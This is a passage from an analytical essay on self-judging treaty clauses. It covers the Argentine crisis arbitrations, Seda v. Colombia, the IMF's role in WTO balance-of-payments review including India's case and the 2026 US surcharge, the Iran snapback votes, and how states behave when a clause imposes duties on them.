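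The Court also has a practical reason for its reluctance. If a self-judging exclusion voids the whole declaration, the Court loses jurisdiction even over disputes the state would have been willing to litigate. Ten states besides the United States have made such exclusions, and five of those are still in force.

*Djibouti v. France* offers an alternative to Lauterpacht's conclusion, at least for treaty clauses. If a court can check whether a state acted in good faith, the state's duty does not depend entirely on its own will. His objection is still strong against a clause that excludes even good-faith review. But striking down the whole treaty would be a poor remedy, because the other parties would lose the treaty's protection along with the exception.

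### One crisis, five awards

In early 2002 Argentina ended the peso's one-to-one link to the dollar. Gas companies had been entitled to set their charges in dollars, but the government converted the charges into pesos at the old rate and froze them. American investors filed claims at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre, under a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Article XI of the treaty allowed measures "necessary for" public order or the protection of a party's essential security interests.

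Argentina argued that Article XI was self-judging although it lacked the words "it considers", relying on American practice after the *Nicaragua* judgment. As Bahmaei and Sabzevari recount, the US State Department told the Senate that it regarded such clauses as self-judging, and American treaties began to include express wording to that effect in 1992. But the treaty with Argentina followed an earlier American model. Kenneth Vandevelde, a former US treaty negotiator, found no public record that the United States had ever told a treaty partner of this view.

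The tribunals in the five best-known cases all held that they could review Argentina's claim. In the earliest award, ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic* (2005), the tribunal wrote that when states intend to create a right to judge such measures for themselves, they "do so expressly". But the tribunals disagreed on whether Article XI excused Argentina.

| Case | Date | Did the crisis excuse Argentina? | Damages | Later fate |
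|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | May 2005 | No | $133.2 million | Annulled in part in 2007; damages stood |
| LG&E | October 2006; damages in July 2007 | Yes, for about 17 months | $57.4 million | Not annulled |
| Enron | May 2007 | No | $106.2 million | Necessity findings and damages annulled in July 2010 |
| Sempra | September 2007 | No | $128.3 million | Annulled in June 2010 |
| Continental Casualty | September 2008 | Yes, for almost all measures | $2.8 million | Upheld in 2011 |

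The tribunals split mainly because they applied different tests. International law has a general defence of necessity, which applies even where a treaty has no exception. The defence is very narrow. The state's action must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the state must not have contributed to the situation. The CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals read these conditions into Article XI. Argentina had little chance of meeting them, because economists can nearly always suggest another policy and governments nearly always have some part in causing an economic crisis.

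The LG&E tribunal began with the treaty and found that Argentina's essential security was at stake from 1 December 2001 until 26 April 2003. It rejected the idea that only war or military action could qualify, writing that an economic crisis can be as severe as "any military invasion". It then used the general defence to support its conclusion, and found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. The CMS tribunal had found that Argentina's contribution was substantial, so the two tribunals disagreed about the facts as well as the law.

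The Continental Casualty tribunal set the general defence aside and borrowed the test for "necessary" measures in GATT Article XX. The tribunal's president, Giorgio Sacerdoti, was a member of the WTO Appellate Body at the time. The tribunal asked how much each measure contributed to ending the crisis and whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative. Nearly all the measures passed. The tribunal awarded $2.8 million for treasury bills that Argentina restructured in late 2004, when the worst of the crisis was over.

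Desierto argues in *Necessity and “Supplementary Means of Interpretation” for Non-Precluded Measures* that neither side of this split interpreted Article XI adequately under the Vienna Convention. The criticism is strongest against the awards that rejected the defence, because reading the general defence into Article XI makes the article almost redundant, since Argentina could have relied on the general defence without it.

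The ICSID committees that review awards reached a similar view of the law but disagreed about the consequences. A committee cannot correct ordinary legal errors and may annul an award only for serious defects, such as a tribunal exceeding its powers. In September 2007 the CMS committee explained that Article XI determines whether the treaty's obligations apply, while necessity excuses a state that has already broken them. The committee found that the tribunal had confused the two, but it left the damages in place and annulled only a finding on a different clause.

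The Sempra tribunal issued its award three days later with much the same reasoning. The annulment committee treated the failure to apply Article XI as an excess of powers and annulled the whole award, although Argentina owed CMS $133.2 million under similar reasoning. A month later, the Enron committee objected that the tribunal in that case had relied on an economist's opinion instead of working out what "only way" means in law.

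The three awards against Argentina are less independent than they look, because Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals. Francisco Rezek sat on both the CMS and LG&E tribunals, and Albert Jan van den Berg sat on both LG&E and Enron. Rezek and van den Berg each signed decisions that reached opposite conclusions about the same crisis, and van den Berg's two decisions came less than eight months apart. Differences between arbitrators therefore explain only part of the disagreement. The evidence and arguments in each case probably mattered too, as did discussion and compromise among the three arbitrators on each tribunal.

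Tribunals have continued to disagree. In *The AES Corporation v. The Argentine Republic* (2025), an ICSID tribunal considered Argentina's treatment of electricity companies during the same crisis, under the same treaty. It rejected the economic crisis defence, as Mealey's reported in *Tribunal Awards $730M To Investor, Rejects Argentina’s Economic Crisis Defense* (2025). It awarded $715.9 million in damages, by far the largest sum in this group, on a claim that was then 23 years old. Wolters Kluwer's *AES v. Argentina ICSID Award* describes the reasoning as consistent with two other awards from the crisis. Argentina is seeking annulment, but Law360's *Argentina Seeks Pause In $732M Arbitral Award Suit* reports that it lost its interim protection from enforcement because it could not post security.

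Two tribunals also disagreed about India's 2011 cancellation of a satellite spectrum contract. India said it needed the spectrum partly for defence. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), a majority accepted the security defence for the 60 percent of the spectrum that India had set aside for military and similar uses. In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), the tribunal rejected the defence altogether. The treaties' wording may partly explain the different outcomes. The treaty in *CC/Devas* covered action "directed to" the protection of essential security, while the one in *Deutsche Telekom* covered restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for it.

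When a clause lacks the words "it considers", independent judges therefore agree fairly well on who decides, but much less on how to decide. Making a clause reviewable does not make its outcome predictable if the treaty leaves judges to choose the test.

### Seda v. Colombia and the "shall find" footnote

Until 2024, no investment tribunal had decided a case on an expressly self-judging security clause. The first such case concerned Article 22.2(b) of the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Colombia, which has the American "shall find" footnote.

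Angel Seda and other American investors were developing Meritage, a luxury hotel and housing complex near Medellín. They had commissioned a study of the land's ownership and obtained an official certificate that the land was not under criminal investigation. Colombian prosecutors seized the land in 2016 under a law on property with criminal origins. A convicted drug trafficker had owned it through a company until 2004, and it then changed hands at least ten times in three years. The investors claimed $255 million, according to ANDJE (2024), the agency that defends Colombia in legal disputes.

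Colombia invoked the security exception only in February 2022, in its last main written submission before the hearing. It argued that the footnote barred any legal assessment of its decision, or else removed the tribunal's jurisdiction. If both arguments failed, Colombia said, the tribunal could check only for good faith. The United States intervened to support Colombia and said that only the two governments could hold each other to good faith. The investors replied that the exception at most prevented the tribunal from ordering Colombia to return the land, and that Colombia still had to pay for it.

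In *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), an ICSID tribunal rejected the investors' reading and Colombia's two main arguments. It held that the clause was self-judging, but that the tribunal could review whether Colombia had invoked it in good faith. It reasoned that states must be explicit if they want to exclude all review. The text did not include the word "non-justiciable," even though Colombia had agreed to that word in a 2009 declaration with India. The tribunal also thought it had a role because the footnote requires it to "find" something. It did not specify a standard of review.

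The tribunal then adopted the plausibility test from the 2019 WTO panel. It accepted that fighting organised crime and drug trafficking was an essential security interest, and it found the seizure plausibly connected to that aim. The investors objected that Colombia had accused them of no crime and had left the suspected criminals' proceeds alone. The tribunal answered that it did not matter whether a better-targeted measure existed. It also declined to decide whether the investors had bought the land in good faith, because Colombian courts were considering that question.

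Colombia therefore won without defending the seizure on the merits. The ICSID tribunal awarded no compensation, though it left the investors free to pursue their case in Colombian courts. ANDJE describes the decision as unanimous and historic. Because Colombia changed its defence late, the tribunal made each side pay its own lawyers and half the arbitration costs.

The tribunal rejected the investors' interpretation partly because it would have left the exception with almost no practical effect. But the tribunal's own interpretation gives the footnote no effect, since the tribunal applied the same good-faith review that a plain "it considers" clause would have received. Before the award, commentators had generally read such footnotes as excluding good-faith review. The tribunal's best answer is that the footnote opens with "for greater certainty", which introduces an explanation rather than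 a new rule. That is a reasonable reading of the phrase, but it does not explain why two governments would require a tribunal to reach a particular result if they wanted it to investigate first.

The award also shows how little a state must do to pass good-faith review when it has no duty to give reasons at the time it acts. Colombia named its security interest almost six years after seizing the land. The tribunal held that the treaty set no deadline, and that criminal investigations develop and can reveal a security concern later. This is fair when the information is new, but it makes a late discovery hard to distinguish from a defence that lawyers thought of during the case. The tribunal said it could not comment on Colombia's tactics. The published award omits much of the evidence on the criminal investigations, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the connection was.

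The investors in *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* have applied for annulment, and ICSID announced a hearing in Washington for 4 and 5 May 2026. No decision appears to be public yet. Whatever the outcome, governments that want to avoid good-faith review now have a reason to write "non-justiciable", as India does, instead of relying on the footnote.

### A scale of review

The rulings can be arranged by how much the invoking state has to prove, from the strictest review to the most nominal.

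| Level of review | What the judges ask | Examples | How the invoking state fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| General defence of necessity | Was this the only way, and did the state avoid contributing to the danger? | CMS, Enron, Sempra | Lost, though committees annulled two of the awards |
| Objective necessity | Was the measure necessary and not merely useful? | Nicaragua, Oil Platforms | Security defence failed |
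| Necessity with some deference | Did the measure help, and was there a reasonable alternative? | Continental Casualty | Won on almost everything |
| Objective reasonableness | Do the measure's design and operation fit its stated purpose? | Whaling in the Antarctic | Lost |
| Good faith with a duty to give reasons | Did the state act honestly and within the clause, and did it explain itself? | Djibouti v. France | Refusal lawful; failure to explain unlawful |
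| Good faith with plausibility | Could the measure protect the interest the state names? | Russia–Traffic in Transit, Seda | Won |
| Nominal | Did the state invoke the clause? | India–Singapore wording; the American reading of the "shall find" footnote | No ruling |

States usually win under good-faith review. The main exception is Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ.

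The same wording can receive different levels of review, as Article XI of the US–Argentina treaty has. So can different parts of a single clause, as under GATT Article XXI.

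## How have treaties shared the decision with other parties or expert bodies?

Independent judges disagreed about how to review Argentina's emergency measures, and a government that reviews its own measures has an interest in the outcome. Some treaties therefore involve others in the decision. They may name a determining body (a person, committee or institution) to decide whether the trigger condition holds. They may also let one party start a process that the others can stop only by acting together. The GATT's balance-of-payments rules partly follow the first approach by giving the International Monetary Fund (IMF) authority over financial facts. The UN Security Council used the second in 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran.

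### What the IMF decides under the GATT

GATT Article XII lets a member restrict imports to protect its balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world. Unlike Article XXI, it does not contain the words "it considers". The restrictions may go no further than necessary to stop a serious decline in the member's monetary reserves or to forestall an imminent threat of one. Reserves are the foreign currency, gold and similar assets that a central bank holds to meet foreign payments. A member with very low reserves may also restrict imports to rebuild them at a reasonable rate.

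"Serious decline" could have caused as much argument as "emergency". The WTO's *Article XII Restrictions to Safeguard the Balance of Payments*, a guide to the article's text and history, records a view expressed at the Havana conference that no fixed amount or percentage would suit every country, because what counted as serious depended on a country's size, its need for reserves and how much its trade varied.

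Article XV:2 gives this judgment to the IMF, which monitors its members' finances and lends to those in difficulty. When the GATT parties deal with such a case, they must consult the IMF and "shall accept" its findings of fact about reserves and payments. They must also accept its determination of what counts as a serious decline in reserves, a very low level or a reasonable rate of increase. But the parties take the final decision.

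A government does not need permission before it restricts imports. In the 1950s the GATT parties considered requiring prior approval and fixed time limits, but neither had enough support. Under a 1994 understanding, a member that introduces restrictions must consult the WTO's Committee on Balance-of-Payments Restrictions within four months. Any WTO member may join the committee. It hears from the IMF and reports to the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial meetings. If the committee cannot agree on a recommendation, it records the members' different views.

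| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Whether to restrict imports in the first place | The invoking state |
| How large the country's reserves are | The IMF |
| What would count as a serious decline | The IMF |
| Whether the restrictions go further than necessary | The committee and the General Council, or a panel if another member complains |
| Whether a panel must accept the IMF's findings | Unsettled |

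### India's reserves

India had restricted imports on balance-of-payments grounds since 1950. By 1997 its restrictions covered 2,714 tariff lines, the categories into which customs schedules divide goods. India relied on Article XVIII:B, a more lenient version of Article XII for developing countries. Under it, reserves need only be "inadequate" rather than "very low", and a threat of a serious decline in reserves need not be imminent.

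India had nearly exhausted its reserves in a crisis in 1990–91, but they had since recovered. In January 1997 the IMF told the WTO committee that the reserves were not inadequate and faced no threat of serious decline. The committee's report shows that the European Communities relied on this assessment at the next meeting, in June. India offered to remove most of the restrictions within six years and the rest within seven, but several members wanted them all removed within five. Although the IMF had answered the financial question clearly, the members could not agree on what India should do, and the committee finished without a recommendation.

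In 1996 the committee found that Nigeria's restrictions "could no longer be justified", but it deadlocked over India's, so the United States filed a complaint in July 1997. Five other members filed similar complaints, and India settled with them by agreeing to phase out its restrictions over six years.

India told the panel that only the committee and the General Council could decide whether its payments position justified the restrictions. In its view, a panel could examine how India applied the restrictions, for example whether it discriminated between countries. India also argued that if a dissatisfied member could go straight to a panel, it would have no reason to join a committee consensus on phasing out the restrictions gradually.

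In the WTO's *India – Quantitative Restrictions* (1999), the Appellate Body rejected this division of powers. The 1994 understanding allows members to use dispute settlement for "any matters arising from the application" of balance-of-payments restrictions, which the Appellate Body read to include whether the restrictions are justified. A panel should take the committee's conclusions into account, but it may rule even if the committee has reached none. This reasoning answered India's legal argument better than its practical one, that the right to litigate weakens the incentive to compromise in the committee. It does weaken that incentive, but without the right to litigate, India could have kept its restrictions for as long as the committee was deadlocked.

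The WTO panel asked the IMF its own questions because the committee had made no determination and India's position might have changed. The IMF replied within three weeks. India held $25.1 billion in foreign currency in November 1997, $5.6 billion more than a year earlier and enough to pay for about six months of imports. The IMF estimated that India's short-term debts and the foreign portfolio investment that might leave the country totaled $16 billion. It would regard a fall in reserves to well below that amount as serious, although it acknowledged that such assessments involved considerable "subjective judgment".

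India disputed the conclusion. The Asian financial crisis had put pressure on the rupee, and the central bank had lost about $2.6 billion in November alone, counting forward commitments, before it changed its monetary policy. India argued that the bank would not have changed its policy without a threat to the reserves. India also proposed four other ways to calculate an adequate level, but conceded that its reserves were sufficient under two of them. Under the third, they fell between the minimum of $16 billion and the desirable level of $28 billion. Only the fourth, which required more than $27 billion, clearly supported India. The panel also had the 1997 annual report in which India's central bank called the reserves comfortable "by any criteria".

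The panel found that India's reserves were adequate and faced no threat of serious decline. India argued on appeal that the panel had delegated its decision to the IMF. The Appellate Body disagreed because the panel had also examined the central bank's report and India's alternative calculations. This issue was easy to decide because nearly all the evidence supported the IMF's view.

Neither the panel nor the Appellate Body decided whether a panel must accept the IMF's findings. The United States said that it must, and pointed out that the GATT parties had always accepted the IMF's conclusions in the end, even over Spain's objections in 1973. India replied that nobody could tell whether governments had felt bound by those conclusions or had just agreed with them. Article XV:2 requires members to accept the IMF's view of "what constitutes" a serious decline, but India argued that the WTO must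 decide for itself whether one has occurred or threatens.

India's distinction makes little difference when the decline has already happened. Once the IMF has said that reserves well below $16 billion would be a serious problem and that India holds $25.1 billion, the answer follows from comparing the two figures. The distinction matters more for a threatened decline, because somebody has to forecast the level of reserves and how far trade policy will affect it. In 1998 the IMF expected India's reserves to fall by between $2.5 billion and $4 billion over the following year, but it still thought India could manage without import restrictions.

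That last opinion went beyond the facts about reserves. Under Article XVIII, other members may not demand that a developing country change its development policy so that it no longer needs its restrictions. The IMF had recommended agricultural reform and fewer product lines reserved for small firms, and the Appellate Body said that requiring such steps would probably have broken this rule. It avoided the problem by accepting the panel's reading that interest rates and similar instruments would be enough. Both sides agreed that the WTO, not the IMF, decides whether a restriction exceeds what is necessary. An expert body asked about a threat will often recommend a response too, and whoever makes the final decision has to separate the finding from the advice. The expert panels proposed for AI agreements could face the same difficulty.

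India lost the case and removed the last of the restrictions in April 2001. It had a strong incentive to comply because the Appellate Body was working and the United States could have obtained permission to retaliate.

### The American surcharge of 2026

In 2026 the United States itself imposed an import surcharge on balance-of-payments grounds. In February the US Supreme Court held that the president could not use an emergency powers law to impose global tariffs. The same day, President Trump announced a 10 percent surcharge on imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to IBFD's *US Trade Court Rules Against Temporary 10% Import Surcharge, Appeal Filed*. Section 122 allows temporary import measures against "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The surcharge took effect on 24 February and could last 150 days unless Congress extended it.

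The United States notified the WTO committee of the surcharge and submitted a document defending it, although it maintains that no panel may review its security measures. A commentary published by WITA, a Washington trade association, had predicted that few people would be surprised if the United States never notified the WTO. When the committee discussed the surcharge on 5 May, members welcomed the transparency but "raised concerns about the necessity of the measures", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Readies for WTO Consultations on Section 122 Tariff* (2026).

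The main dispute was about what to measure. The United States told the committee that the most appropriate indicator of its position was the current account, which is the balance of trade in goods and services together with investment income and transfers. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, describes the written questions that four members submitted in June. China asked whether American reserves had seriously declined, and whether the American approach would let any country with a trade deficit invoke Article XII. Brazil asked which of the article's conditions the United States was relying on, and how it had allowed for the dollar's role as a reserve currency. New Zealand asked how the situation amounted to a serious decline in reserves. Türkiye questioned the exclusion of imports from Canada and Mexico.

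The text of Article XII favours these critics, because its test is a country's reserves. A country can run a current-account deficit for decades without losing reserves, provided that foreigners keep lending to it or buying its assets. The United States has done so, helped by foreign demand for dollars. It could point out that the article begins by referring to a country's "external financial position", which is broader than its reserves, and requires regard for special factors, but those factors affect only how to assess the reserves.

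For these consultations, the IMF provides a statement on the country's reserves and payments. Its public comments at the time gave the United States limited support. Gulf Times reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called the American current-account deficit "too big" but not an immediate or pressing concern. The IMF also described the United States' declining net investment position as a potentially important vulnerability. Lawder quotes Nigel Chalk, the head of the IMF's Western Hemisphere department, as saying that cutting the government's budget deficit would be the best way to reduce the current-account deficit. The IMF therefore seemed to see a long-term problem with a domestic remedy, which is hard to reconcile with an "imminent threat" to reserves.

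The arguments were nearly the reverse in 1971, when President Nixon imposed an earlier import surcharge. The United States argued that the IMF's findings entitled it to limit the quantity of imports under Article XII, and that it could therefore choose a less harmful surcharge instead. Other members objected that the surcharge broke American tariff commitments. WTO members have since agreed to prefer surcharges to quantity limits, so in 2026 the form of the measure mattered less than whether the United States met the condition for using it.

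The committee never publicly resolved that question. The surcharge ended on 24 July, and when the committee met again on 2 October, members noted that this had concluded the consultations. They adopted a report on 12 October, subject to confirmation, and sent it to the General Council. The WTO (2026) summary of the review mentions no finding on whether the United States had met the conditions of Article XII.

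The timing of the review favoured the United States. A government has four months to begin consultations, so a surcharge that lasts five months can be almost over before the committee has to discuss it. According to Kanth, the United States told the committee in a 2 June document that it did not envisage relaxing the surcharge gradually, because the period was so short. Another member could have requested a panel, but the surcharge would have expired long before a panel could report.

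The US Court of International Trade acted sooner, holding on 7 May that the surcharge was unlawful under section 122. As China told the committee, the court found that the trade and current-account deficits the president cited were not the measures of a balance-of-payments deficit that Congress had in mind. The government appealed. EY (2026) explains that the order protected only the State of Washington and the private plaintiffs, so other importers had to keep paying until July. The court applied an American statute rather than the GATT, but it examined a similar condition and ruled within three months.

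India's case and the American surcharge show that an expert body can narrow a dispute without ending it. Once a panel was ready to use the IMF's figures, India had little left to argue. In 2026 the United States preferred a different indicator, and nobody with the power to reject that indicator did so before the surcharge ended.

### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

The nuclear agreement of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Under the Security Council's normal rules, a new sanctions resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions on Iran.

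Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, has the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted rather than on whether to reimpose them. A participant in the agreement first notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the agreement. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again at the end of the 30 days.

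Keeping the sanctions lifted therefore requires nine votes and no veto. If France notifies the Council and the other fourteen members think it is wrong, France can still restore the sanctions by itself by vetoing the resolution. Germany could also start the process, but it has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to vote against the resolution, or at least seven members to vote against it or abstain. This procedure became known as "snapback".

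The word "believes" in Resolution 2231 resembles the "considers" of a self-judging clause, and the resolution does not require anyone to confirm the belief. The nuclear agreement provides for discussion first, starting in a joint commission of the participants. The complaint can then go to their foreign ministers or to a three-member advisory board, whose opinion is not binding. In the resolution, the Council states only that it intends to take the board's opinion into account. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Iran's nuclear sites and reports its findings, but its reports do not start or stop the process.

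The participants accepted this one-sided procedure for a limited time. The power to restore sanctions was to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in May 2018. His administration later proposed a resolution to extend an expiring UN arms embargo on Iran, but the Security Council rejected it on 14 August 2020. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and eleven members abstained.

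Six days later the United States notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. Governments disputed whether the United States could still use the procedure, though few denied that Iran was exceeding the agreement's limits on enriched uranium. The United States argued that Resolution 2231 names it as a participant and that the Council had never changed that text. Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Iran all said that a country that has left an agreement is no longer a participant in it.

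The American argument has some support in the wording, because the resolution lists the participants by name and contains no rule on how a participant loses that status. But under that reading, a government could abandon its own commitments under the agreement and still enforce everyone else's. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American move. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, said it could not take further action without a consensus, and the Council never voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

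The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned. Nearly every other government ignored this, and the UN Secretary-General told the Council that he would not act while it was uncertain whether the process had taken place. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The reversed veto did not help the United States because the dispute was about who could start the process, and the resolution does not name anyone to decide that. In practice, the other members decided it by refusing to take part. A clause that lets one party act alone still depends on the others accepting that this party is entitled to use it.

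### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the agreement. On 28 August 2025, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, they notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, and the IAEA had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The three governments offered to delay restoring the sanctions if Iran returned to talks, gave inspectors access and accounted for the uranium.

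South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 and the agreement by six months to allow more negotiation, and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on the night of 27 September.

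| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who notified the Council | United States | Britain, France and Germany |
| Date | 20 August | 28 August |
| Main objection | The United States had left the agreement | The three had broken it and skipped its dispute procedure |
| Vote on keeping sanctions lifted | None | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| Response | Nearly all Council members rejected the restoration | The three and the European Union applied the sanctions; Iran, Russia and China rejected them |

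Iran did not deny exceeding the limits. It said the agreement allowed it to reduce its compliance after the United States withdrew and the Europeans failed to deliver the promised economic benefits. It also argued that the three European states had given up their status as participants, partly through their response to the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Europeans had raised the same objection against the United States in 2020, but it was weaker here because the three had stayed in the agreement and continued to take part in its meetings.

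Russia and China supported Iran and also objected that the Europeans had never completed the nuclear agreement's dispute procedure, which the agreement requires a participant to go through before turning to the Council. The Europeans said they had started the procedure in January 2020 and had tried for years to resolve the matter. Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant, so the Europeans had the better argument on the resolution's text. The objection is stronger if the Council meant to incorporate the agreement's procedure when it endorsed the agreement.

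Nobody had the authority to rule on these objections. The Council voted only on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, which a government could support or oppose for reasons unrelated to Iran's compliance. The process produced a result within 30 days, as its drafters intended, but no finding that Iran was in significant non-performance.

The European Union reimposed its own sanctions on 29 September. On 18 October Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that its restrictions had ended. This depends on their earlier claim that the old UN sanctions had not been restored in September, because the resolution does not expire in this way if they have already returned.

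The Council could settle the disagreement with a new resolution, but the ordinary veto would apply, so either side could block it. Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, but they could hinder enforcement, because the committee of Council members that oversaw the earlier sanctions makes decisions by consensus.

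## What changes when a clause creates duties instead of lifting them?

A security exception releases the invoking state from an obligation, so its trading partners worry that it will claim an emergency too readily. When an activation clause imposes a duty, the state that bears it usually has a reason to deny that the trigger condition holds. An ally that would rather stay out of a war, for example, may call an attack a border incident. States may want a duty to take effect when it falls mainly on others, as the governments that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 did.

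Schill and Briese treat self-judging clauses as a safety valve, but the same wording weakens an obligation more when the clause creates a duty. A state must invoke a self-judging exception to escape an obligation that already binds it, whereas under a self-judging duty it owes nothing until it declares that the condition holds. It can therefore avoid the duty by doing nothing.

Lauterpacht's objection to duties that depend on one party's will applies better to clauses that create duties than to exceptions. In his opinion in *Norwegian Loans* (ICJ, 1957), he distinguished duties of that kind from those in treaties that no court can enforce. Those treaties still bind, he wrote, because they define the duty and neither party has to accept the other's reading of it. A duty-creating clause can therefore be binding without a court, provided that the state bearing the duty does not decide for itself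 whether the trigger condition is met.

### How burdened parties have behaved

In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and to stop using them within 60 days of that report unless Congress authorises the operation. In practice, the president decides whether there are hostilities. *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman, 2020) counts 105 reports of deployments up to the end of 2019 and classes 38 of them as involving actual or imminent hostilities. Yet between 1975 and March 2017, presidents cited the subsection that starts the 60-day clock only once, after the end of an operation to recover the ship *Mayaguez*, which Cambodia had seized.

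The 60-day clock became an issue again in 2026. As Anderson (2026) recounts in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, the United States began attacking Iran on 28 February and the deadline fell on 1 May. That day President Trump told Congress by letter that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. But American forces were still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian-flagged vessel on 19 April. Trump also made clear in the letter that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). In July the administration notified Congress that it was restarting the war, which Ordoñez and Martínez (2026) describe in *Trump's Iran notice aims to reset war powers clock* as an attempt to start a new 60-day period.

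Anderson thinks the deadline has some effect. Presidents have adjusted the pace and scope of operations so they could claim to comply, and Trump has avoided openly defying the law. Bridgeman found that presidents have largely obeyed the duty to report deployments, although their reports are often ambiguous. Reporting is much less of a burden on a president than ending a campaign. A treaty could use this difference by requiring states to disclose the relevant facts and having someone else decide whether those facts trigger the heavier duty.

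Governments have also been slow to disclose damaging information when a treaty requires it. The International Health Regulations require them to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain outbreaks. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, states frequently failed to report under the 1969 version, while other states routinely imposed excessive restrictions on trade and travel. China at first feared that disclosing SARS would harm its economy. WHO members revised the regulations in 2005, but *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* describes continuing delays, including local ones that set back the global response to COVID-19 by several weeks. Some of these delays may reflect weak health services rather than concealment.

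### Reviewing a refusal to declare

A tribunal that reviews a security exception starts with a measure that has a date and a text. If a government has declared nothing, the tribunal has no date or text to start from. The government may have studied the evidence and found it insufficient, or it may have deliberately avoided looking at it. The tribunal would have to establish when the government should have made a decision before asking whether it acted honestly.

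In 1953 Lauterpacht thought that good faith could rescue self-judging clauses. By 1957 he had changed his mind, partly because he thought a court could tell a mistaken claim from an arbitrary one only by examining the merits. Later courts have partly avoided this difficulty in cases about exceptions by testing the reasons governments gave. When a clause creates a duty, a government that stays silent gives no reasons to test, so the court would have to examine whether the condition holds, which is the question the clause reserved for the state.

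Very few refusals would fail the plausibility test, because a state could nearly always find a respectable ground for thinking the condition was not yet met. A refusal would be implausible if the government's own conduct contradicted it. The Hong Kong panel relied on American documents to reject an American claim of emergency. A tribunal could similarly use a ministry's budget request or a statement to parliament against a government that denied the event had happened. Refusing all access to the evidence is more ambiguous, since a state may have real secrets to protect.

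Outside measurements can also discredit a denial. In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Atmospheric modelling traced it to the southern Urals, the location of Russia's large Mayak nuclear complex. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that Russian authorities repeatedly denied Mayak's involvement and that no country had accepted responsibility. A tribunal could have found that a release had occurred without relying on the country concerned, but it could not do so for an event that leaves no trace abroad.

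Complainants are also harder to find. An import ban hurts identifiable exporters, who notice it immediately, whereas a failure to declare may harm nobody until much later, or may harm every party a little. American courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete, particular injury, and Anderson writes that this often leaves it unclear who, if anyone, can sue over a decision to go to war. Individual members of Congress generally cannot, though soldiers sent to fight might. Treaty drafters can avoid the problem by letting any party complain without proof of loss.

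Drafters would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A state that relies on an exception normally has to prove that it applies. A state that accuses another of ignoring a trigger condition would normally have to prove that the condition holds, using evidence that the accused state controls. The treaty could instead require each party to certify at fixed intervals that the condition does not hold, and to attach its evidence. Failing to file a certificate would then be a breach, and a tribunal could review the reasons given in those that were filed. France's failure to give Djibouti reasons led only to a declaration that France had broken the convention, so the treaty might also treat a missing certificate as a finding that the condition holds.

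### When should a judge declare?

A simple model shows how far a burdened state's judgment may differ from the parties' common interest. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that the trigger condition holds. A false activation costs F and a missed activation costs M. Declaring then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, because the declaration is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × M. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

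*p* > F / (F + M).

The figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from any real treaty. The costs to the other parties are the total costs to all parties minus the costs to the state that would bear the duty or use the exception.

| Clause | Whose costs | F | M | Declares when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a duty | All parties together | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Creates a duty | The burdened state | 5 | 3 | 0.625 |
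| Creates a duty | The other parties | −4 | 6 | Declares at any probability |
| Lifts a duty | All parties together | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lifts a duty | The invoking state | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Lifts a duty | The other parties | 1.8 | 0 | Never declares |

In the duty-creating example, the parties together would want a declaration once the condition was 10 percent likely. The burdened state would wait until it was 62.5 percent likely, because it bears the burden of a false activation and suffers only a third of the harm from a missed one. Under the exception, the invoking state would instead act at a probability of 17 percent, although the parties together would want it to wait for 67 percent.

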